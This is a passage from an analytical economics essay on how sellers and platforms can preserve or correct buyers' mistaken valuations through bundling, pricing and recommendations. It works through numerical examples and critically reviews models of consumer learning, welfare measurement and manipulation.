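The half-and-half bundle is the zero-surprise bundle, so the customer still believes that coffee is worth 1.20, as the proposition implies, and the café earns 0.08 more on coffee later. But the café gives up 0.175 today, so the bundle beats selling coffee twice only if δ is above about 2.2. Bundles with less pastry cost the café less today but do less to preserve the customer's belief. The best of these, with roughly a fifth pastry, beats selling coffee twice once δ reaches about 1.8. A café that cares equally about both periods therefore earns more by selling only coffee.

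Discovery is also profitable only under certain conditions. Suppose the customer rates pastry at 0.6 and coffee at 1.1, and a pastry costs the café 0.10. Pastry's true margin is 0.90, but its estimated margin is 0.50, compared with 0.60 for coffee. One pastry raises the customer's estimate of it to 0.76, so selling pastry twice earns 0.50 + 0.66δ, while selling coffee twice earns 0.60 + 0.56δ. If the café can also use mixed openings, starting with pastry is its best choice once δ exceeds about 1.6. The customer then pays 0.76 for a second pastry that is worth 1.0 to them.

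If the pastry costs 0.20 instead, its true margin of 0.80 is still well above 0.60, so under Proposition 6 the café should choose discovery. But after one tasting the café can earn only 0.56 on the pastry. If it opens with the zero-surprise bundle, which is now one-fifth pastry, it earns 0.56 today and can earn 0.60 on coffee later. Discovery earns 0.40 today and 0.56 later. It earns less in both periods, so it is the worse choice for any δ.

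The proposition fails here because its proof assumes the seller later collects the true margin, but a single tasting closes only 40 per cent of the gap. Assuming little luck doesn't help, because the variance of luck doesn't appear in the formula the buyer uses to revise their estimates. Less luck makes the revision more predictable but not larger. Discovery in one step requires a buyer with so little experience of the good that one trial can change their opinion a lot.

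### Every overcharge is a disappointment

The buyer pays x′β̂ for a bundle that is worth x′β to them, so the overcharge is x′Δβ and the average consumption surprise is −x′Δβ. When the café sells a coffee for 1.20, it overcharges by 0.20 and the customer is disappointed by 0.20 on average. The seller therefore can't profit from an error without giving the buyer evidence against it.

A zero-surprise bundle therefore sells for exactly what it is worth. The seller earns nothing from the buyer's error on that sale and only preserves it for a later one, which will begin to correct it. If the buyer instead undervalues a good, a seller who wants the buyer to discover it has to sell it below its true value, and the buyer's pleasant surprise equals that discount.

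If a buyer has had a good z times and it has no links to other goods, one more tasting moves their estimate by 1/(z + 1) of the surprise, which leaves z/(z + 1) of the error. The next tasting leaves (z + 1)/(z + 2) of that, so after k tastings the error is z/(z + k) of its original size. It halves once the buyer has doubled their number of tastings. For example, a buyer who has had a coffee twice and values it at 1.20 when it is worth 1.00 to them pays 1.20, then about 1.13, 1.10 and 1.08. The overcharges add up to 0.81 over ten sales and only 1.68 over a hundred.

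More experienced buyers take longer to correct their errors, but their errors are usually smaller. The typical error is the standard deviation of luck divided by the square root of z. A newcomer may be badly wrong but will find out quickly, while a regular may stay wrong for years, but by too little for the seller to charge much for it.

Bundles can prolong this process but can't prevent it. The weighted total error, Δβ′ZΔβ, limits how much a seller can overcharge as well as how far it can enlarge a mistake. Leaving luck aside, each sale lowers this number by the square of the overcharge, divided by 1 + x′Wx. The number can't fall below zero, so the overcharges must shrink toward zero whatever the seller serves. For the café customer it starts at 0.08, so a hundred sales can bring in at most about 3.7 in total overcharges, an average of less than 0.04 a sale, however the café mixes its portions.

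Engineers use the same least-squares rule to teach a machine how a system responds. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) proves that the prediction error goes to zero even if the inputs never vary enough to reveal the system's true parameters. Similarly, the café customer may never learn how coffee compares with pastry, but will eventually pay the right price for whatever they keep buying.

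Luck complicates this slightly, because an unusually good or bad morning creates new errors in the buyer's estimates that an attentive seller could exploit. But each such morning changes the estimates less as the buyer gains experience. A buyer who forgot old visits would be a better target, because their opinions would never settle and the seller could keep setting prices to exploit new mistakes.

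### Longer relationships

Della Lena and colleagues say in a footnote that they use two periods only to simplify the exposition and that similar trade-offs arise over an infinite horizon. They don't prove this, and the café example suggests that the balance changes.

In the two-period formula, the half-and-half opening pays if δ exceeds 2.2. The formula counts every later purchase at the price of the first, but the customer would learn from each of those purchases too, so the threshold doesn't mean that two or three later purchases for each one now are enough. If the café sells one coffee per visit and doesn't discount the future, opening with the half-and-half bundle beats selling coffee throughout only if at least eight coffees follow. Even then it gains less than a tenth of one per cent, and only because pastry is cheaper to supply.

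The case for manipulation fails over a longer period. Profit on any sale is the bundle's true margin plus the overcharge. Since the overcharges fade, average profit can't stay above the best true margin, which is pastry's 0.55. Selling a coffee at every visit earns 5.71 over ten visits, compared with 4.79 for a pastry at every visit, but from 46 visits onwards the pastry plan earns more. Over 46 visits, selling one coffee at the inflated price and then 45 pastries earns 24.5, compared with 24.1 for coffee alone and 24.2 for pastry alone. So a patient seller in this example ends up teaching the customer the truth about pastry, although under Proposition 6 it should preserve the customer's false belief about coffee.

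Carl Shapiro reached a related conclusion for a single product decades earlier, in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1980). He considers a monopolist whose buyers differ in how much they care about quality. The buyers all start with the same wrong idea of the product's quality and learn the truth when they first use it.

If buyers expect too much of a product, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it to reach people who haven't yet tried it and been disappointed. The price eventually falls below what a monopolist would charge informed buyers, then jumps to that level and stays there. *Optimal Pricing of Experience Goods* (Shapiro, 1983) calls this milking a reputation, and finds that buyers' initial mistake has no long-run effect.

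If buyers expect too little of a product, the seller uses a low introductory price to persuade them to try it. Each of these sales costs the seller money, so it usually stops before it has informed everyone who would buy at the normal monopoly price. Some people therefore underrate the product permanently. This loss resembles the celeriac problem, except that here a seller would gain from solving it but finds it too expensive to solve completely.

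In another version in Shapiro's thesis, reputation moves towards the truth faster when sales are higher. The seller therefore sells less than would maximize immediate profit while buyers overrate the product, and more while they underrate it. These are again manipulation and discovery, carried out through quantity. With only one product, a seller can slow learning only by turning customers away. The central model adds a seller with several products, who can slow learning with a bundle and keep selling, though the café figures show that the gain can be small.

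In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), a seller chooses a product's design and sets a price, and the buyer then decides in each period whether to buy and learn more. When the buyer is very patient, the seller can earn nearly as much as it would from an informed buyer. It offers the design that creates the most value net of cost and prices it just below its true average value. The buyer learns what the product is worth but keeps almost none of the surplus.

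### A seller who doesn't know the buyer's tastes

Proposition 7 is about a seller who has the purchase history but knows neither the true tastes nor the estimates. It expects every good to have an estimated margin of zero on average, so it has no favourite. It has to offer the same bundle in both periods, with a length of one. It also expects the same surprise from every bundle. Profit in the first period is then zero on average whatever it offers, and what remains to maximize is

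δ × [x′Wx / (1 + x′Wx)] × expected surprise.

The fraction is how much of a surprise the buyer attributes to having misjudged the bundle. In the café it is a quarter for the popularity-biased bundle and a half for the correlation-breaking one. A seller that expects buyers to be disappointed wants them to learn as little as possible, so it offers the popularity-biased bundle. If it expects them to be pleased, it wants them to learn as much as possible and offers the correlation-breaking bundle. Della Lena and colleagues liken this second choice to Spotify's "Discover Weekly" playlist and similar efforts to add variety.

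The result is elegant but depends heavily on its assumptions. With neutral margins and an expected disappointment of 0.1, the popularity-biased bundle loses 0.025δ and the correlation-breaking bundle loses 0.05δ. Every bundle loses money, so a seller free to close would do so. The result also requires the seller to charge exactly the buyer's estimated value without knowing it. A real shop that had to post a price would lose some sales by guessing too high and some revenue by guessing too low, and it would learn about its customers from their responses.

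Proposition 6 depends on the seller teaching the buyer with one bundle and selling another, which is impossible if the same bundle must be used in both periods. Della Lena and colleagues defend this restriction as describing a platform with a stable algorithm that can't favour a few goods too heavily. The restriction may suit a playlist better than a shop that changes its offers every week.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the average surprise is the same for every bundle. In the main model, the average surprise depends on what is in the bundle, and it doubles if the portions double. If a coffee alone and a pastry alone each bring an average surprise of 0.1, a bundle with 0.71 of each brings 0.14. A surprise that is the same for every bundle can come only from a misjudged baseline, and the main model assumes that the buyer knows it.

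Suppose instead, more naturally, that the café expects customers to undervalue both goods by 0.1. The advice for an optimistic seller was to offer the correlation-breaking bundle, which is pastry minus coffee. That bundle now gains nothing, because the two errors cancel and leave no surprise. A coffee alone gains 0.04δ, and the popularity-biased bundle gains 0.035δ.

If the café instead expects customers to overvalue both goods by 0.1, these gains become losses. The popularity-biased bundle loses the least among bundles with positive amounts, as Proposition 7 implies. So the pessimistic half of the result holds in this example, but the optimistic half doesn't. This is weak support for the conclusion that platforms promote hits because doing so slows learning.

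### Rivals, refunds, reviews and curious buyers

So far the buyer has had one seller and no way to complain, compare or investigate. If a second café opens nearby with the same coffee, pastry and costs, competition pushes the price of a coffee towards 0.50. Neither café can then earn a margin of 0.70 from the customer's belief that a coffee is worth 1.20. Discovery also becomes less profitable, because a café that introduces customers to pastry can't stop its neighbour from selling it to them afterwards. Both strategies therefore need goods that rivals can't easily match.

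When rivals sell different products, learning can protect a seller. According to *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026), Villas-Boas (2004) shows that learning after purchase can create brand loyalty and change how forward-looking firms compete on price. Competition can also produce too much learning. In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2000) study a new product whose performance everyone can observe. In a single market, buyers try the product more than is efficient because of the sellers' pricing combined with buyers' learning from each other's purchases.

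Refunds directly reduce this profit, because buyers who find they have overpaid can return the product. A shopper who pays 120 for a coffee machine and then lowers their estimate of its value to 110 will return it if they can get the full price back. Whether a seller willingly offers such terms depends on its customers. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models a seller who sets a price and a refund and later advises each customer whether the product suits them.

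A seller offers generous refunds when customers are skeptical of sales talk, because losing money on returns gives the seller a reason to advise them honestly. If customers take the advice at face value, the seller sets stingy refund terms and profits from their inflated beliefs. A seller with enough market power can leave these customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Buyers in the central model are just as unsuspecting, though their errors come from experience rather than a salesperson, so a seller who exploits them has little reason to volunteer a refund.

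Reviews let buyers learn about products they haven't tried. A customer who always buys the set could read what people think of the coffee alone. But if everyone buys the set, the reviews won't separate the coffee from the pastry. The seller may also influence how many reviews buyers write. In *Optimal Pricing Schemes in the Presence of Social Learning and Costly Reporting* (2022), writing a review takes effort, and the monopolist can pay buyers a bonus for it. It sets a high bonus when it wants buyers to learn about the product and a low one when it doesn't.

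Even without control over reviews, a monopolist may end buyers' experimentation too early. Weng (2010) finds in *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Social Learning* that this happens when buyers learn from their own and others' good experiences, but that the amount of experimentation is efficient when they learn from bad ones.

A buyer could order the coffee by itself to find out what it is worth to them, but in the central model they would expect to gain nothing from knowing. The seller sees every change in the buyer's estimates and always charges the new estimated value, so the buyer expects no surplus from any future purchase, whatever they learn. It therefore makes sense for buyers not to experiment, unless they can keep what they learn to themselves or buy elsewhere.

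Suspicion can also limit the seller. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) studies a different mistake, in which consumers expect to resist temptation and then give in. A monopolist can charge them for the sensible choice they think they will make. This is harder when consumers' awareness that they may give in responds to the contracts on offer than when their naivety is fixed.

*From Doubt to Devotion* (Gan and Wu, 2023) studies a sceptical buyer who learns privately whether a service, such as marketing software, suits them. The seller already knows this from its data, while the buyer finds out by using the service. The seller would earn most on average by charging for the whole period at the start, before the buyer learns anything that could help them hold out for a lower price.

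But a seller with a good match is more optimistic about the buyer's experience than the buyer is. If this gap is wide enough, the seller gains by offering a free trial and charging more afterwards. In the equilibria that Gan and Wu describe, sellers with good and bad matches offer the same trial, so the buyer can't infer the match from the offer. The buyer continues at the higher price only after a good enough experience. Sellers' incentive to prove a good match can distort the terms so much that both kinds of seller would earn more if neither had data on the match.

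## Who loses, and how the loss is measured

A buyer who misjudges a good may overpay for it, pay less than it is worth to them, or buy the wrong thing. Della Lena and colleagues separate these outcomes for a monopolist who serves one buyer in a single period. They compare a buyer who acts on mistaken estimates with the same buyer acting on their true tastes. In both cases, the seller charges exactly what the buyer thinks the bundle is worth.

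A mistake can change the price of the bundle the seller would have sold anyway (the price effect). It can also change which bundle the seller chooses (the bundle effect).

### Splitting the loss

Let x be the bundle the seller would offer a buyer who knew their own tastes, and y the bundle it offers the mistaken buyer. The informed buyer pays x′β for something worth x′β, and so keeps only the baseline satisfaction α. The mistaken buyer pays y′β̂ for something worth y′β, and so keeps α − y′Δβ. The difference splits into a price effect and a bundle effect, in that order:

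change in consumer surplus = −x′Δβ − (y − x)′Δβ.

Profit is x′(β − γ) with the informed buyer and y′(β̂ − γ) with the mistaken one, where γ lists the costs. It splits the same way:

change in profit = x′Δβ + (y − x)′(β̂ − γ).

When we add the two lines, the price effects cancel, because whatever the buyer overpays the seller receives. This leaves

change in total welfare = (y − x)′(β − γ).

The signs of the bundle effects follow from revealed preference, the principle that a seller who picks one bundle over another must expect to earn at least as much from it.

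1. The seller offers the mistaken buyer y, although x was available. At the estimated values, y must therefore earn at least as much as x, so (y − x)′(β̂ − γ) ≥ 0. The bundle effect on profit is never negative.
2. The seller would offer the informed buyer x, although y was available. At the true values, x must earn at least as much as y, so (y − x)′(β − γ) ≤ 0. This is the change in total welfare, which is therefore never positive.
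3. Subtracting the inequality in step 2 from the one in step 1 removes the costs and leaves (y − x)′Δβ ≥ 0. The bundle effect on the buyer is minus this amount, so it is never positive.

Step 2 works because a monopolist who charges buyers their full valuation wants to sell an informed buyer the bundle with the most value net of cost. That bundle is also best for society, so a mistake that changes it can only reduce that net value.

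### A wine shop

Suppose a shop sells each customer one bottle, either red or white, and one customer has the following tastes.

| | Cost | True value | Estimated value | True margin | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| White | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

If the customer knew their tastes, the shop would sell them the red for 15 and earn 10. Instead it sells them the white for 9 and earns 4.

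The customer's surplus falls by 2. If the shop had kept selling the red, its price would have dropped from 15 to 8 and the customer would have gained 7. Instead, the shop switches to the white and overcharges the customer by 2, leaving them 9 worse off than if it had kept selling the red. The shop's profit falls by 6. It loses 7 because the customer would pay that much less for the red, and recovers 1 by switching to the white, which now has the better margin. Total welfare falls by 8 because the shop now sells a bottle worth 2 more than it cost instead of one worth 10 more.

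The 7 and the 9 are hypothetical, because the shop never offers the red for 8. The customer's only actual loss comes from paying 9 for a wine worth 7 to them. In general, the change in consumer surplus is −y′Δβ, which depends only on the error about the bundle the seller actually sells. Other mistakes by the same customer give quite different results.

| Estimated values (red, white) | What the shop sells | Change for the customer | Change for the shop | Change in total |
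|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | White for 9 | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 12 and 7 | Red for 12 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 and 6.5 | White for 6.5 | +0.5 | −8.5 | −8 |
| 15 and 20 | White for 20 | −13 | +5 | −8 |

A customer who slightly undervalues the red still gets it and pays 3 less, without any waste. A customer who undervalues both wines can end up slightly better off even though the total falls by 8. The shop would want its customer to make only the last mistake, greatly overvaluing the white.

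### The cost of a mistake and the cost of steering

These figures measure what misjudged tastes cost, given a particular comparison. They don't measure the full cost of a seller's steering, for three reasons.

Losses are measured against what each side would get if the customer were informed and the monopolist took all the gains. An informed customer pays 15 for the red and ends up no better off than the baseline, so they lose nothing by missing it. Suppose the customer thinks neither wine is worth more than 4, so the shop sells them nothing. They miss a wine worth 15 to them, but their measured loss is zero and the shop's is 10. By the same standard, someone who would have loved celeriac but never tries it loses nothing.

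The customer loses much more from the same mistake when shops compete. If competition pushes both prices down to 5, an informed customer buys the red and gains 10, while the customer who values the wines at 8 and 9 buys the white and gains only 2. The total loss is still 8, but the customer bears all of it. The customer also bears the whole loss in a supermarket that charges everyone 6 for either bottle. Most shops post prices instead of tailoring them to each customer's valuation, so the loss of 2 is probably a poor guide to how much their customers lose from such a mistake.

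The calculation also stops after one sale. Suppose the customer has had each wine once, on separate occasions, and another bottle closes half the gap between their estimate of that wine and its true value. A shop that sells the white first earns 4 now and 3 on the next visit. If it sells the red first, it earns 3 now and 6.5 on the next visit, because the customer then values the red at 11.5. Selling the red first is better for the shop if the next visit counts for at least 0.3 as much as this one. The customer then gains 7 on the first bottle and 3.5 on the next, so a mistake that costs them 2 in the one-period calculation gains them 10.5 over two periods. Della Lena and colleagues say that distortions of this kind can cause persistent inefficiency, but a one-period comparison can't show persistence.

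Finally, the calculation takes the buyer's error as given. To find the cost of steering, we would have to compare a steered buyer with the same buyer left unsteered, who would also have made mistakes. For example, if the café sells two coffees in a row to the customer who overvalues coffee by 0.20, it overcharges them by 0.20 and then by 0.12. If it opens with four fifths coffee and one fifth pastry, it overcharges them by 0.12 and then by 0.158.

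The mixed opening, which protects the customer's opinion of coffee, benefits the café if the later sale counts for more than about 1.8 times as much as the earlier one. It leaves the customer worse off than two coffees would only if the later sale counts for more than about 2.1 times as much. Between those figures, both gain because the bundle includes some pastry, which creates more value than coffee. The customer still loses either way compared with one who knew the truth. A seller can therefore deliberately preserve a buyer's error and profit from it without leaving the buyer worse off than ordinary selling would.

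### Are there true tastes to measure by?

These calculations all assume that the red is worth 15 to the customer no matter how the question is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no such number and construct a preference when a question requires one.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, a safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. A long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe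 bet.

Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, tried with David Grether to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. They tested thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the bet with the larger prize and lower odds, because naming a price draws attention to the prize while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic also describes an experiment in which 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

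If the wine customer is like these people, switching from red to white can count as a loss or a gain, depending on how value is measured. Suppose their choices imply that the red is worth 15 to them and the white 7, but when asked to name prices they say 9 for the red and 12 for the white. The switch is then a loss of 8 measured by their choices but a gain of 3 measured by the prices they name, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

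Della Lena and colleagues reply that evaluations can shift even when tastes are fixed. This explains opinions that change as experience accumulates, but not the casino players' behavior. The players knew the odds and payoffs, and they didn't need to try anything between choosing bets and pricing them. A buyer with one set of estimates would have ranked the bets the same way both times.

A better reply comes from Slovic's own review, which reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is only partly reassuring, because the penalties may teach people to be consistent without revealing a taste they had all along. But Slovic is concerned with important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as careers, homes and surgery. Someone who eats the same yogurt every week can draw on their reactions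 to it when asked what they prefer. Even then, it would be worth checking that people's choices and the prices they give rank the products in the same order before estimating anyone's loss.

### Measuring by choices alone

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) responds to unstable preferences by defining welfare by what people choose, without looking for true preferences behind the choices. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the other when both are available. If the person's pick changes with, for example, the default or how the options are described, the evaluator accepts that there is no answer as to which is better. This method gives the same results as ordinary welfare economics when choices never conflict, and nearly the same results when the conflicts are small.

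Consumer surplus then becomes a range. Suppose the wine customer will pay up to 9 for the white in some circumstances and only 7 in others, and the shop sells it to them for 9. If both kinds of choice count, the loss is between 0 and 2, because the customer needs no compensation if we go by the choices where they would pay 9, and needs 2 if we go by those where they would pay only 7.

To narrow the range, an evaluator has to exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which the person misunderstood the options, for instance because they overlooked something, forecast the consequences wrongly or learned too slowly from experience. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of traffic coming from the right. The visitor's choice doesn't show a wish to be hit. Evidence for excluding a choice could come from a simple test of knowledge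 or from neuroscience.

The buyer in the central model doesn't fit this list neatly. They forecast wrongly, but they learn as fast as their evidence permits, and Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options by the information available to that person. By this definition, someone who pays 9 for the white has made a reasonable choice of an uncertain wine, and later disappointment doesn't make it a mistake. A seller who picks the buyer's experiences can therefore harm the buyer, judged by the buyer's true tastes, without leading them to make any choice that an evaluator could clearly disqualify. Bernheim and Rangel mention excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but applying this requires a separate account of manipulation.

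So the approach still involves an argument about true preferences, but the argument is now about which choices to exclude. The approach treats every remaining choice as beyond criticism, so the verdict depends on the exclusions. Its advantage is that the evaluator must state and defend each one. Bernheim, writing alone, sees serious conceptual difficulties in the obvious alternative, measuring well-being directly. Asking buyers which of their choices they trust doesn't help either, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, the answer is just another choice, with no special authority over the others.

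### A wrong without a loss

Many people would object to a shop that secretly managed their tastes even if they ended up no poorer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) explain why in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Overpaying is one possible result, but in their view the deeper harm is to autonomy, because a manipulated person acts for reasons they can't recognise as their own, and perhaps towards ends they didn't choose.

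This harm occurs even when the manipulator means well and succeeds. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them. Susser and colleagues think a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could outweigh the harm and justify manipulation, but that such cases are rare.

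A café that serves the coffee and pastry set to keep a customer from discovering that they overvalue coffee seems to fit the definition. The customer knows what they are eating but not why the café chose to serve it, and could hardly work that out. The weakness the café exploits is less clear, because the customer in the model reasons perfectly well. The best candidate is their history, which happens to leave them unable to tell how much they like each good on its own. Susser and colleagues count a person's particular circumstances as vulnerabilities, alongside the biases that most people share.

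A recommender that slows buyers' learning by accident doesn't count as manipulation, because nobody intends the effect. Della Lena and colleagues stress that such effects can arise without designers understanding them. Buyers can therefore lose money on a platform that isn't manipulating them. A shop can also manipulate its customers without causing them any loss.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that whether influence is hidden doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, but this looks like manipulation. Conversely, a nurse may do things during an operation that the patient doesn't notice, without manipulating anyone. Klenk instead proposes that manipulators are careless, which he later restates as indifferent.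 His example in *Rethinking Manipulation* is people who choose what fake news to share in order to show which group they belong to, not to reveal reasons to anyone.

The difference matters when a seller discloses what it is doing. A café that put up a sign saying "we sell these as a set so that you won't notice the coffee is ordinary" would no longer be hiding its influence, but it would still be choosing the bundle because the bundle reveals nothing about the coffee. Klenk's view also seems to separate discovery from manipulation better than covertness does. If a shop gives a customer an underrated wine so that they find out how good it is, the shop has chosen that trial partly for what it reveals, even if it doesn't mention its margins.

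Both accounts have trouble measuring the size of the loss. A shop has to stock something, and any selection shapes what its customers learn, so there is no neutral set of experiences against which to measure interference. Susser and colleagues accept that benefits can outweigh the harm to autonomy but give no method for weighing one against the other. A regulator could use their account to decide which practices to look at, but not to calculate damages.

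### A buyer who comes to love the good

We can add prices to the example of the person who disliked olives in January and loved them by June, after months of deliveries from a meal service. The service charges 8 for every dinner. Its mushroom dish is worth 10 to the customer and costs the service 5. The olive dish costs the service only 3, and the service keeps sending it without explaining why. The customer would have valued the olive dish at 6 in January and values it at 14 in June.

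If the customer always had this taste and only needed to discover it, the true value was 14 from the start. Judged by true tastes, the service has then benefited the customer, because each olive dinner leaves them 4 better off than a mushroom dinner. The service also earns 2 more from each olive dinner.

If eating olives changed the customer's tastes, that standard would give two answers. Judged by January's tastes, each olive dinner leaves the customer worse off by 4 and reduces total welfare by 2. Judged by June's tastes, each one leaves the customer better off by 4 and raises total welfare by 6. We could value each dinner by the customer's tastes on the day they ate it, which would give losses in winter and gains by summer. But we would still have to decide whether giving someone a new taste is itself a benefit, and the model can't answer that because it holds tastes fixed.

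Slovic's argument gives reason to doubt the figures of 6 and 14, since the customer might have given different numbers if the question had been worded differently. It gives less reason to doubt that something changed, because someone who has eaten a dish for months can also draw on that experience when answering.

The customer chose mushrooms over olives in January and olives over mushrooms in June, so under Bernheim and Rangel's rule neither is unambiguously better. An evaluator who excludes the January choices as ill-informed will favour the olives, and one who excludes the June choices as manipulated will favour the mushrooms. The case for excluding the January choices is fairly good if the customer discovered a taste they already had. It is weak if their taste changed, because then they were right in January about what they liked.

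For Susser and colleagues, the service wronged the customer in either version if it deliberately hid what it was doing and exploited a weakness, however much the customer now enjoys the dinners. That complaint would largely disappear if the service had written in January, "we earn more on the olives, and we think you'll come to like them". The customer could then have agreed or refused, even though the dinners might have been the same.

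It is therefore most useful to find out whether the customer discovered the taste or acquired it. Ratings after each dinner might show this, but the service's delivery records can't, because they look the same in both versions. A customer with an undiscovered taste should enjoy the olives from the first plate, apart from luck, while one whose taste is changing should dislike them at first and enjoy them more as the months pass.

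## Other models of sellers facing buyers who learn

The café customer's experience of a coffee reflects, on average, how much they really like it. Other models make different assumptions, and whether buyers lose depends largely on these. In some, early experience is misleading, or a seller raises what buyers will pay without giving them any experience. In others, buyers choose what to find out, or seeing fewer products benefits them because prices fall.

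### Products that hide their faults

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study an online platform whose products can seem better than they are for a while, a property they call "glossiness". It can come from an attractive appearance, for example, or from costs that arrive late. Their working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the full mathematics.

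Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0. The platform offers one product at a time and sets its price. Good products never produce bad news, so a single piece of bad news proves that a product is bad. A share λ of the bad products start out glossy, and none of the good ones do. A glossy product produces no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at rate ρ, so gloss lasts 1/ρ on average. A bad product without gloss produces bad news at rate γ.

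The user knows all this and becomes more confident in a product the longer nothing goes wrong. The platform sets the price equal to the user's current estimate of the chance that the product is good, so the price rises with the user's confidence. The user learns only from bad news or its absence. Unlike the café customer, they can't learn from their own satisfaction, which would reveal the quality immediately.

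The platform can then use data on similar users to see which products start out glossy. Only bad products are glossy, so it knows that these are bad. The user doesn't realise the platform knows this, and so infers nothing from what the platform offers.

Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones start out glossy, and γ is 1 per month. The user will pay 0.50 for any new product. The table shows the chance that three months pass without bad news.

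| Product | Gloss lasts ten months on average | Gloss lasts two weeks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 82% | 10% |
| Not glossy | 68% | 68% |

If gloss is brief, a glossy product soon stops selling, so the platform avoids it. The user then pays 0.50 for a product with a two-thirds chance of being good. If gloss lasts, the glossy product is more likely to get through the first three months, and the price the user pays for this worthless product climbs from 0.50 to about 0.70.

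By six months the glossy product has fallen behind, with 61 per cent against 67 per cent for the other, so a platform that cares enough about later profit would still avoid it. The theorems therefore take the platform's impatience as given and show that the platform does better by manipulating if the gloss lasts long enough.

Without the extra data, the user breaks even on average, because the price equals a correct estimate of the product's value. With the data, the user's payoff and total welfare both rise if gloss is brief enough and fall if it lasts long enough, while the platform's profit rises in both cases. The theorems don't cover durations in between.

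Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss lasts, each extra product raises the platform's profit and lowers the user's welfare, provided that the platform already has enough products and the user has little idea which are better. The platform chooses the product, so the user doesn't benefit from a wider range as a buyer normally would. A wider range also makes it more likely that the platform has a glossy product. In the example, where one product in four is glossy, the chance of having at least one is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten.

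### What the seller knows about the buyer

A platform can use knowledge of a buyer's tastes to recommend products they will enjoy, or knowledge of their weaknesses to recommend products they will overrate. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, separate these cases. Their buyer sees one product at a fixed price and forms one impression of it, equal to its true value minus its price, plus a mistake. An intermediary picks the product that the buyer is most likely to purchase. It may have information about true values, mistakes, or overall impressions.

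The effect depends on how well the buyer would do if products were offered at random. A buyer "buys reasonably" if the products they accept benefit them on average, and "refrains reasonably" if the products they reject would have hurt them on average. Every buyer does at least one of these. Hidden fees can easily stop people from buying reasonably by making products look cheaper than they are.

The table shows calculations for three of the paper's examples, with a buyer who takes impressions at face value. True values and mistakes both have a standard deviation of 1. In these examples, steering on mistakes is strong enough that the buyer accepts whatever the seller offers.

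| Average value of a product, net of price | Average gain from a random offer | Average gain under strong steering on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.05 | −2.00 |

In the top row, the buyer rejects too many good products, so a push to buy more helps them. Heidhues and colleagues suggest life insurance as a possible case, since there is evidence that working-age people buy too little of it. In the middle row, the buyer makes reasonable choices both when buying and when refraining. Weak steering would help this buyer by removing products they badly underrate, but strong steering eliminates their gain. In the bottom row, any steering on mistakes harms the buyer.

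Strong steering on true values helps every buyer. Steering on impressions helps anyone who buys reasonably, since impressions partly reflect true values. But if the intermediary also sets prices, has perfect information and can choose among many products, it charges for the buyer's overestimate. Steering on mistakes then harms every buyer, and steering on impressions usually does too. Steering on true values still helps, because the intermediary keeps the price well below the product's value to avoid losing the sale if the buyer misjudges that value.

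Heidhues and colleagues think real platforms mostly practise steering on mistakes and impressions. They point to Bing, which found that moving text from the body of an advertisement to its title raised annual revenue by more than $100 million. The product was the same in both versions, so the test could measure only how presentation affects buyers' judgments. Heidhues and colleagues admit their conclusions about actual practice are somewhat speculative.

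### Raising what buyers will pay

In Dai and Koh's *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024), a designer, such as a platform, can use targeted advertising to raise any person's willingness to pay by any amount, at a cost that grows with the size of the increase. A monopolist then sets one price for everyone. The model leaves out buyers' experience.

In the main example, people's original valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cost of a push rises with the square of its size. The last column below measures consumer surplus using the original valuations.

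| Advertising | Price | Share who buy | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Equal push for everyone, chosen for profit | 0.57 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Targeted, chosen for profit | 0.82 | 82% | −0.19 |
| Targeted, chosen for consumers | 0.27 | 94% | 0.25 |

Targeting lets a monopolist have both a high price and many customers, when it would normally have to choose between them. The profit-seeking designer raises every valuation between 0.18 and 0.82 to exactly 0.82. It spends nothing on people who would buy anyway or who would cost too much to persuade.

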